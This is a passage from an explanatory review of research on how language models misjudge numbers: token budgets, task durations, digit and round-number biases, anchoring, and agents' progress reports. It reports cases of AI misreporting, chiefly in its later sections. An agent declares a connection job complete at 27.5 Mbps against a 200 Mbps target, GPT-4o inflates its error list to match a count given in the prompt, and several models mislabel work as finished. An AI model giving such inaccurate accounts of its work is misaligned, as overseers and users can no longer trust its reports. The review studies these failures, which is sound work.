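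Later models appear to rush less. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that when its agents built whole applications with Sonnet 4.5, compaction was not enough to stop them from finishing early, so the developers had to clear the context window completely and pass written notes to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that the resets had become "dead weight" with the newer model. Neither account measures whether the models' token figures are right, and a model could keep understating its remaining tokens without acting on the error. There seems to be no published measurement of how accurately any later model reports this number.

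### Tokens a job will need

Errors about future token use are better documented. Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their token use before starting a software problem, with the code and tools available to inspect. Every model tested tended to underestimate, making the problem look like it needed fewer tokens than it did. The predictions also tracked actual use only loosely, with a correlation of 0.39 at best.

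The agents predicted the tokens they would read less accurately than the tokens they would write. The program resends the entire history to the model at every step, which may be part of the reason. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 and so on up to 100,000, or 2.55 million tokens in total. An agent that counted only the final history would forecast about 4% of that total.

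Human judgement of a problem's difficulty also only weakly predicts how many tokens a model will use. Experts sorted the same problems by how long a programmer would need to solve them. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

### Forecasts during the job

Forecasting should get easier as a task proceeds. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* by asking for a new estimate after every turn. They first let a model do a task with no budget limit and recorded each step and its resource use. Then they replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, the model received the history so far, the amount already used and the total budget. It had to give a range for the amount still needed or answer that finishing within the budget was impossible. Because the model made its estimates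 from a recording, the tokens it spent on them did not count toward the task's usage.

The model knew its usage so far, so any error came from the forecast. For a run that succeeded, a range earned a score only if it contained the true remaining amount:

score = 1 − (high − low) / true

A range that missed the true amount scored 0, as did an answer of "impossible", and no score could fall below 0. Suppose the run needs another 1,000 tokens. A range of 800 to 1,200 scores 1 − 400/1,000, or 0.6. A range of 700 to 950 scores 0 because it misses the true amount by 50 tokens. A range of 200 to 1,800 contains the true amount but also scores 0, because its width of 1,600 is greater than that amount.

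The tests used four environments:

- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, here with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
- **Search-R1** requires several searches to answer a question, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench** consists of real software problems, and the agent had up to 160 turns for each.
- **Warehouse** is a simulated business with separate limits on money, time and storage space, built from the sales data of a real American electronics distributor.

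Lin and colleagues recorded 128 runs per model in each environment, except for SWE-bench, where they recorded 64. The hit rate is the share of cases from successful runs in which the range contained the true amount:

| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 36.5% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
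| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 17.3% |

Only one of the 20 hit rates is above half, and only slightly. The prompt for the token tasks asked for the narrowest range that would still contain the true amount, so the models were not just giving up coverage to keep their ranges narrow. Being better at a task didn't guarantee better estimates. Opus solved more Search-R1 questions than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but Sonnet's ranges contained the true amount more often.

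In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models' ranges for what they would need were too low more often than too high. Lin and colleagues count the misses on each side but do not give their average size, so users cannot tell from this result how much money or how many tokens to add to an estimate.

The format of the test may have contributed to this, because a model that expects to need more than the remaining budget has to answer "impossible", which removes the highest estimates from the ranges. But the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a pilot study on Sokoban and Search-R1, all five models gave a single number instead and still guessed too low more often than too high at the start of the task.

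In Warehouse, simple arithmetic often forecast spending as well as the models did. Lin and colleagues calculated what each run would still need if it kept using money and storage space at its average rate, so a business that had spent $30,000 in 3 of 12 turns would need another $90,000. The models usually forecast storage space better than this method did, especially early in a run. A developer can add the calculation to an agent in one line of code.

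### Recognising a lost cause

This optimism is most harmful when the task is going to fail. On failed runs, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero in Search-R1, where runs were too short for early stopping to save much.

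The program probably achieves these savings despite such late warnings because it acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later. GPT-5.2, which saved the most, also gave the most false alarms. It wrongly answered "impossible" at 6.6% of the points it judged in successful runs, compared with 2.2% for Opus.

Training can improve both kinds of judgement. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban forecasts, its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges contained the true amount 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. With similar training, the figure for costs in Warehouse reached 78.5%. But models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

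### From tokens to seconds

A model without a clock might estimate time from the amount of text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the token-time hypothesis. It treats the duration of a reply as

time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model can estimate how long a reply takes to generate by multiplying the number of tokens by the seconds per token. It can roughly guess the number of tokens from the text, but it has to assume the seconds per token. A 600-token reply takes 12 seconds at 0.02 seconds per token and a minute at 0.1. This method works even less well for a user's messages, because someone may spend ten minutes typing one line or paste in ten pages at once.

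Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths. The models had to decide which reply had taken longer to generate, assuming that one system had written both at a constant speed. Their accuracy ranged from 67% to 92%, and rose to between 93% and 100% when the prompt included the token counts.

The results were worse when the cues disagreed. In one version, timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time, as could happen on faster equipment, and the timestamps determined the right answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.0% on this version, but adding correct token counts to the prompt lowered its score to 40.1%, because the counts led it to choose the longer reply more often. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 99% with or without the counts. A developer who gives timestamps to a weaker model may therefore get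 better answers by leaving out the token counts.

This experiment shows that models associate longer text with more time, but not that they can time their own work. It also doesn't show that they can estimate time in numbers, since they only had to choose between two replies.

### How long a job will take

Garikaparthi did ask models for numbers about their own work. The study gave four models 68 tasks, from a "hello world" program to a long essay. Each model first estimated in seconds how long a task would take it, then did the task while a program timed it. The table shows the estimate divided by the true duration:

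| Model | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 |

GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long, while the two small open models usually guessed too low. The small models' mean ratios of estimated to actual time are above 1 only because a few very high estimates outweigh the rest, so the means misrepresent the direction of the typical error. The headline finding that estimates overshoot by four to seven times applies only to the two OpenAI models.

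OLMo's errors also depended on how hard the task was. Its estimates were 1.79 times the true duration on easy tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. A slope below 1 gives the same pattern in the fuel example.

The models also didn't allow properly for the time they spent reasoning. GPT-5's median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.78 at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.78 at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the fall to the work taking longer, which brought the actual time closer to GPT-5's overestimates. Qwen3-8B's estimates were already too low, and turning on reasoning lowered its ratio from 0.78 to 0.59.

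Telling a model about its mistakes may improve its later estimates. GPT-5 overestimated by an average factor of 13.2 on one set of tasks. After it was told how far it had overestimated one task, its average on a new set was 2.3. But the two sets contained different tasks, only five each, so some of the improvement could be due to the choice of tasks.

Newer models still tend to guess too high, but by less than older ones. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected forecasts for 222 tasks, including science questions, office work and research projects, and compared each forecast with a separate run in which the agent had no time limit.

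| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Average lean | Typical miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3 times too high | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 times too high | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 times too high | 2.6 times |

The last two columns separate bias from noise. Sol mostly overestimates, so dividing all its forecasts by three would improve them. Astra and Fable err in both directions, so a single correction would do little for either.

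An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows how a forecast can look accurate by luck. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 how long it would take to rebuild various programs from scratch. Both tended to forecast roughly an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus seemed well calibrated because its jobs happened to last about that long, with an average duration of 85 minutes against an average forecast of 99. GPT-5.5 worked much faster, so its average forecast of 72 minutes was about four times the actual average of 17.5. Opus was no better than GPT-5.5 at predicting how long each job would take.

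Garikaparthi suggests that models overestimate because they have learned how long such work takes people. This is probably part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models therefore estimated that they would be faster than people, but Sol, at least, still overestimated its own time.

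### How long a job took

Without a clock, a model can only guess how long a task took, just as it can only guess when forecasting. Immediately after finishing a task, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for work that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for work that had taken 19. OLMo's typical estimate was close, at 30 seconds for work that took 27, but its estimates for individual tasks did not rise and fall with the true durations at all.

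Garikaparthi also tested the models on six longer tasks that involved using tools, such as building a web page or fixing a program. GPT-5 finished each task in 41 to 75 seconds but had predicted it would take 6 to 26 times as long. Its estimates afterwards ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual duration.

GPT-4o's errors changed direction with the length of the run. Before two short runs, of 8 and 12 seconds, it overestimated the time by factors of 11 and 15. Its other four runs lasted just over ten minutes each, and its forecast was too low for three of them. After these long runs, it estimated only 1% to 5% of the true time, for example 30 seconds for ten minutes. The lengths of the four runs differed by at most seven seconds, which suggests that a time limit cut them off, but a user who relied on GPT-4o's recollection would not have suspected a problem.

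Current agents do much better, mainly because they can find the time in their own records. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished runs had taken. The records of such runs usually contain log timestamps and tool-call durations. When these were available, Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the actual time, even without a clock. After the researchers removed the time cues, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's grew to a factor of about 2.6.

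Those last figures include many answers that the models gave only when pressed. In 29 of 46 cases without time cues, Astra gave no number until the researchers asked for its best guess. For someone reading a status report, leaving the number out would have been more useful than guessing.

The agents' use of a clock also shows that monitoring time differs from forecasting it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for a set period, it finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, although its forecasts of how long it would need were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. Fable finished within 5% of the requested time in only 4% of runs. In one run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, which gave the current time but not the time at which it had started. It then paced itself as if the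 work had just begun and answered after 15 minutes.

### Directions of error

Models tend to underestimate how many tokens a job will use but overestimate how long it will take. This is surprising because jobs that use more tokens normally take longer. By the token-time formula, a model that made both errors on the same job would be underestimating its writing speed. However, none of these studies collected both estimates from one model on the same job, so the difference may instead come from the choice of models and tasks.

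In the table, an error is alarming if it makes the situation look worse than it is, and reassuring if it makes the situation look better. For durations, a longer time counts as worse.

| Quantity | Models | Direction | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left in the window | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too low | Alarming | Cognition |
| Tokens a software problem will take | Several leading models | Too low | Reassuring | Bai and colleagues |
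| Tokens, money or other resources still needed | Five models in four environments | Too low more often than too high | Reassuring | Lin and colleagues |
| Time a short task will take | GPT-5, GPT-4o | Too high | Alarming | Garikaparthi |
| Time a short task will take | OLMo3-7B, Qwen3-8B | Usually too low | Reassuring | Garikaparthi |
| Time an agent's job will take | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Usually too high | Alarming | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko |
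| Time a short task took | GPT-5, GPT-4o | Too high | Alarming | Garikaparthi |
| Time a ten-minute run took | GPT-4o | Far too low | Reassuring | Garikaparthi |

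## Reference values that pull numbers towards them

When a model has to guess a quantity, its guesses can cluster around a particular number, called a reference value, whatever the true value is. In the fuel example, the reference value was the level R in the fitted line. A reference value may come from the training text, where some numbers are more common than others, or from a number mentioned in the prompt.

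### Small digits

In many collections of real figures, such as town populations, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the share that begins with each digit d from 1 to 9:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This comes to about 30% for the digit 1 and less than 5% for the digit 9. Growth is one reason. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with a 2, but a town of 9,000 has to grow by only 11% before its population begins with a 1. If a town grows at a steady rate, its population therefore begins with a small digit for much longer than with a large one.

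In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) tested whether language models learn this skew. They first counted the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text and found that they closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models seven kinds of mathematics problem, chosen so that all ten digits were equally common in the correct answers. An unbiased model would use each digit about 10% of the time. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 were much too rare.

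The preference was stronger in the mistakes. The researchers recorded the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer, reading from left to right. For Mistral 7B, these digits closely followed Benford's law. The model therefore seems to default to common digits mainly when its prediction is uncertain.

To test whether the preference causes mistakes, Shao and colleagues switched off a few of the models' neurons, the small units that do the calculations. They chose the 0.01% that most strongly favoured the digit 1 and switched them off only while the model was writing digits. They tested four models on four kinds of problem. The share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations, in one case from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy hardly changed, rising in 11 combinations and falling in four, never by more than 1.5 percentage points.

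Most of the answers that became correct had contained a wrong small digit, which supports the idea that the preference causes some mistakes. But the change also made some correct answers wrong. On one task, it corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, yet accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so about 5.8% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong. Any disturbance to a model might correct some answers and make others wrong. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

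### Small digits and low numbers

A model that writes small digits too often does not necessarily report numbers that are too low. If the fuel is at 37% and the model writes 17%, the report is 20 points too low. But if the fuel is at 7% and the model puts an extra 1 in front, it writes 17%, which is 10 points too high.

Some of the errors that Shao and colleagues print are too low and others are too high. Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list, 8.26, but mistook the number before it, 1.81, for the last. In another case, a model correctly worked out that 366k = 5856, then gave k as 161 instead of 16, about ten times too high.

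The list example is closest to a status report because the correct figure was in the prompt and the model only had to find and restate it. Llama was more accurate when the digits were 1 or 2 than when they were 8 or 9.

If a model gets only the first digit wrong, the direction of the error depends on how the true values are distributed. The average first digit is about 3.4 under Benford's law and 5 if the digits 1 to 9 are equally common. Suppose a narrator guesses the first digit of a two-digit fuel reading according to Benford's law and gets the second digit right. If the true readings are spread evenly from 10% to 99%, its reports will be about 16 points too low on average. But if the true values also follow Benford's law, as sales figures often do, its guesses will be too high as often as too low.

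### Random numbers

To study what models write when every answer is equally good, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 lines of open-weight models for a random whole number between 1 and an upper limit of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

Earlier studies typically put such a question to a model about 100 times and counted the answers. Ansari instead calculated the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities, which removes the effect of chance. For a model that writes one digit at a time, the calculation is:

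P(17) = P(1) × P(7 after 1) × P(stop after 17)

Without the last factor, the probability of the answer 1 would include every answer that begins with 1, such as 17.

Most of the model lines had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. In all 15 lines where both versions gave usable answers, the tuned version spread its answers less evenly. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B. For a number between 1 and 30, its base version gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, close to the 3.3% of a fair draw, while its tuned version gave 17 a probability of 99.96%.

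The table shows how often the models chose certain kinds of number, where 1.00 is the share in a fair draw. The first two rows leave out the highest number in each range.

| Numbers | Base, 1 to 30 | Tuned, 1 to 30 | Base, 1 to 100 | Tuned, 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Lowest and highest number | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

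Tuned models almost never chose a multiple of 10, while base models chose them about as often as a fair draw would. The results for 1 to 100 are more reliable because the only multiples of 10 left in the shorter range are 10 and 20.

The most likely answer varied between models in the longer ranges. Between 1 and 10, it was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models. Between 1 and 100, 42 was the most likely answer in only 13 of 33. Tuning made 17 more likely in ten model lines and less likely in five. A developer therefore can't correct every model for the same number.

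People have similar habits. In studies that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Tuning data may pass such habits on to models, but Ansari did not test this. The study covered only models with at most 8 billion parameters and relied mainly on one wording of the question.

### Round numbers in stated confidence

Models tend to give round numbers when they report their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

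Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Llama 4 Maverick most often reported 90, and GPT-5.2 most often reported 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases.

These favourite values were higher than the models' accuracy. Gemini was right 79% of the time when it reported 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it reported 95.

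The models' reported confidence still clustered near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100, and they still favored round numbers on irregular scales such as 0 to 73. If the models had converted their confidence to the new scale, they would have had no particular reason to report 50 out of 73.

In this test, every model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, even though the 0 to 100 scale allowed five times as many steps. On a measure where 1 is ideal, the coarser scale improved GPT-5.2's score slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89.

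### When round numbers attract

The two tasks probably have opposite effects because round numbers mean different things in them, though neither experiment tests this explanation. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people use multiples of 5 for approximate figures, while a number such as 52 implies precision. A round number therefore suits an estimate, but it suits a random choice less well because 50 looks more deliberate than 47. A model that imitates people would round its estimates and avoid round numbers when choosing at random.

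Models may also favor some numbers partly because those numbers are common in ordinary text. Ulmer and colleagues found that 100 is especially common as a percentage in newspaper articles, and 50 in books and Reddit comments. The more common a percentage was in text, the more often models tended to give it as their confidence, but the relationship was only weak to moderate.

A narrator reporting a fuel level could be drawn towards either a round number or a precise-looking one. It may write 50% if it has to estimate the level without seeing the gauge, or 47% if it is making up a gauge reading for a story, because 47% looks more like a real reading. Both habits have appeared in other tasks. Models that lost count of a long list often guessed 500 or 1,000, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave very precise but wrong figures for its remaining tokens.

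### A count stated in the prompt

A number in the prompt can have a much stronger effect than a habit from training. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, measured this with the ErrorBench test. Six models had to list the grammatical errors they found in 123 passages from essays by learners of English, then give the total. Each passage had four sentences and between three and seven errors, according to a human annotator.

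Yang used five versions of the prompt. One asked whether the passage had any errors, and another said that it had some. The other three gave an exact number of errors, which was the annotator's count, two more, or two fewer. The table shows the average signed error in the reported total for four of the versions. The last column shows the average difference between the totals reported with the high count and those reported with the low count.

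| Model | No count given | Two too low | True count | Two too high | Shift from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 | 0.1 |

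The high and low counts differ by four, so the answers of a model that always repeated the stated count would shift by four. The GPT and Claude models' answers shifted by 82% to 94% of that amount, and the two Gemini models' answers by about 5% or less. When the stated count was too high, the GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in at least 93% of their answers, while the Gemini models never repeated it.

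However, the Gemini models were no more accurate, because they reported too few errors whatever the prompt said. Their results may reflect a strong tendency to list few errors more than resistance to the stated count.

Whether a reference value raises or lowers a model's report depends on what the model would have reported without it. Without a stated count, GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors in an average passage and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported about 2, compared with the annotator's 5. A stated count that was two too high therefore lowered GPT-5.4's reports by more than five and brought them closer to the annotator's count.

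The lists of errors changed along with the totals. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one, the word "theirselves", when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave a count of six, the model listed six. The five additions were four spaces before punctuation marks and an article before the word "depression", and none matched the annotator's other three errors. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 with no count in the prompt but only two with a count of two.

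Yang describes the four spaces as nonexistent, but they may have been in the text sent to the models, since language datasets often contain spaces around punctuation. Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged such spaces in its passage, when it had no count to reach. If the spaces were there, GPT-4o padded its list with real but trivial faults, not invented ones, and the same spaces may explain part of GPT-5.4's very high counts.

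Models could also report the correct total without finding the right errors. In a second test, they had to write out corrected versions of 83 of the passages. Telling them the true count raised a score for the total by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a score for the corrections by only 0.04. A developer who checks only the total could therefore think a model had counted carefully when it had repeated the number it was given.

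The prompt stated the count as a fact, so the models may have trusted the user or followed what looked like an instruction. Yang does not separate these explanations from a pull towards the number itself. The stated counts were also never more than two away from the true count, and a model might ignore a far less plausible claim, such as that four sentences contain 40 errors.

### Irrelevant numbers

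Psychologists call it anchoring when an estimate shifts towards a number mentioned beforehand, even if the number has nothing to do with the question. In a classic 1974 experiment, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) asked six small, old models similar questions and calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. A higher number in the prompt usually raised the average answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

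Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then give its own estimate. For example, the researchers asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then how many it has. They asked each question 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one, and calculated an anchoring index:

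index = |median after high number − median after low number| / (high number − low number)

The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates given after two reference values, divided by the difference between those values. If reference values of 3,000 and 1,000 produce median estimates of 2,200 and 1,400, the index is 800/2,000, or 0.4. It is 0 if the model ignores the reference values and 1 if its estimates differ by as much as the reference values do. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

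The other 40 questions followed an unrelated statement. In one case, the model read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then estimated the weight of a pelican in kilograms. The researchers counted an effect if the statement changed the estimates consistently and by more than 20% on average. The change could be in either direction, so a shift away from 114 would also count.

By these standards, the numbers affected between 22% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The smallest model was the most susceptible, and Qwen3 235B with reasoning on was the least. Unrelated statements usually had less effect than comparisons. For GPT-4o, they affected 13% of the questions, while comparisons affected 37%. This makes sense, because a number in a comparison could be a hint about the answer, while a number in an unrelated statement has no bearing on it.

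### Where anchoring arises inside models

Huang and colleagues also used ten of the questions to trace the effect inside Llama 3.1 8B. The number in the prompt mattered mainly in the early layers, the first steps of the model's processing.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, mapped anchoring pathways in more detail in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers. They began each question with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on a low or a high number. In a neutral version, they replaced the number with a row of Xs.

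All four models gave answers closer to the number they had been shown. The effect was largest for the tuned Qwen model, where a low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the distance between the lowest and highest options, and a high number raised it by 20%. For the tuned Llama model, the changes were 6% and 2%.

The researchers then looked for which connections between parts of the model produced the effect. They ran each question with the neutral sentence and with the slot-machine number. They then kept a small set of connections at their values from the neutral run and gave all the others their values from the run with the number. If the model's preference for the correct answer returned to its neutral level, those few connections accounted for most of the effect. In the base Qwen model, keeping the most important 5% of connections at their neutral values removed 92% of the difference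 that a low number had made.

Within each model, about two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high numbers. This is consistent with a single mechanism that pulls estimates towards whatever number is present, rather than separate mechanisms for raising and lowering them. The connections were in the middle and later layers in Qwen but in earlier layers in Llama, so the early location that Huang and colleagues found does not hold for every model.

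Tuning also changed which connections mattered. When Owusu and colleagues chose the 5% of connections from the tuned Qwen model and tested them in the base model, those connections recovered only 29% of the difference. A developer who reduces anchoring by changing a model's internals may therefore have to repeat the work after further training.

Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests that anchoring depends on the model's confidence. An irrelevant number can change an answer that would otherwise be right if the model is unsure, and can leave a wrong answer unchanged if the model is confident. For status reports, the risk would then be greatest when the model has no reading to rely on.

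### Attempts to reduce the pull

Simple instructions do little. Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models and measured the share of questions that the numbers still affected:

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background information on the topic | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
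| Further training on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The last remedy made the model reason in two stages. It helped Llama most, but for Qwen it reduced the effect of comparisons and increased the effect of unrelated numbers. The two models built for reasoning had the lowest shares of the 11 models in the main test, at 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o had 27% without such training. Reasoning models are also large, so their size may explain part of the advantage.

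Another idea is to ask for several estimates and average them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on newer models with 50 factual questions. The prompt gave the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5, and described this number as the output of an unrelated random number generator. The model then gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates.

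Asking for five estimates instead of one greatly reduced the reference number's effect on Qwen3 8B but increased it on gpt-oss-120b. With one estimate, Qwen3 8B's answers after the high number were typically about 2.2 times its answers after the low one, close to the 2.25 ratio between the numbers themselves. With five estimates, its answers differed by a factor of 1.3. The answers from gpt-oss-120b differed by about 3% with one estimate and 17% with five.

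One explanation for the mixed results is that the five estimates are not independent. The model writes them one after another in the same reply, so the same number in the prompt can pull all five towards it, and averaging them cannot remove that shared error.

The irrelevant numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when they gave a single estimate. However, a preliminary check showed that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many answers to questions of this kind, and a model that knows the answer doesn't need to guess. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would estimate something it cannot know, such as a fuel level missing from its prompt.

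### A direct test on narrated state

None of these experiments has a model report a changing quantity whose true value is recorded in a game engine or log. A random number has no true value, and the anchoring questions are about fixed facts that the model may have learned in training. ErrorBench comes closest because the errors are in the text given to the model, but the model still has to find and count them.

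Good models restate supplied figures almost without error in short texts, though they occasionally use a remembered fact instead. When the prompt plainly states the true value, such as a fuel level, another number elsewhere in the prompt may have no effect. That other number is more likely to affect the answer when the model has to calculate the value, rely on a vague summary or guess.

A developer could test this in the space game by varying the true fuel level and a second number in the prompt independently. The reports would then give a line with two slopes:

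reported = a + b × true + c × reference

Here b is the same slope as before, and c measures how much the report moves with the reference number. Suppose the fuel is at 37%, and the model reports 30% when the prompt mentions 20, but 60% when it mentions 80. The report moves 30 points for a change of 60 in the reference, so c is 0.5. References of 20 and 80 are better than 50 because a model may write 50 by default.

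The developer would run the test with the gauge reading in the prompt, with only the starting level and each burn, with a summary, and with no fuel information. The second number's role should also vary, and it could be a random number, the fuel left on another ship, or the level that triggers a warning light. A model that has no reading can reasonably use another ship's fuel as a clue, so only the random number would clearly show that irrelevant numbers influence the answer.

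Some runs should omit the second number to show the model's normal bias, which was large for several models in ErrorBench. The same runs could compare a saga with a plain report, since the effect of dramatic narration on numbers also lacks a proper test. If c is near 0 when the gauge is visible but rises when it is hidden, the developer can solve the problem by supplying the reading, without removing every other number from the prompt.

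## Reports of progress and completed work

An agent's own progress is also a numerical state, such as having checked 412 of 1,150 customer records. The agent can report it as a stage ("testing the fix"), a share ("60% done"), a count ("all 240 files read") or a claimed improvement ("this change will bring in more sign-ups"). A count is the easiest to check, because a log shows which files the agent opened. A share is the hardest, because few jobs have a true percentage to compare it with. If an agent has found a bug but not yet fixed it, nothing in the log shows whether the job is 40% or 80% complete.

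Software also uses these reports. After each turn, the program running an agent has to decide whether to continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys how 17 widely used agent frameworks make that decision. Thirteen rely on the model's output, which may be an agreed phrase, a call to a "finish" tool, or a reply with no tool call. Only three normally use the program's own rules, and the documentation for the remaining one doesn't make clear which method it uses.

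A wrong report can end a job early. In one test run, a customer's connection had to reach 200 Mbps, but the agent declared the job done at a measured 27.5 Mbps, and the program stopped. A program can also mistake an ordinary message for a report of completion. In the coding framework OpenHands, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", so an agent that pauses halfway to explain a problem gets the same status as one that has completed the work.

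### Stage tags while work is under way

Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of stage reports on τ²-bench, an existing benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, here with mobile phone faults. They left the tasks unchanged and added one instruction, which was to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO means that the agent is still gathering information.
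- READY means that it is about to act and has changed nothing yet.
- POST_OBS means that it has changed something but the job is not done.
- COMPLETED means that nothing remains to be done.

A program determined the correct tag, without looking at the model's tag, by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. The environment's state does not reveal whether an agent is gathering information or about to act, so the program accepted either of the first two tags until something in the environment had changed.

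Eleven models attempted all 114 tasks. Four of them nearly always left out the tag, while the other seven included it in at least 93% of the messages that needed one, called checkpoints. The table gives the share of correct tags for these seven and for Claude Opus 5, which has results for 106 tasks.

| Model | Work under way | Job complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
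| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 16% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

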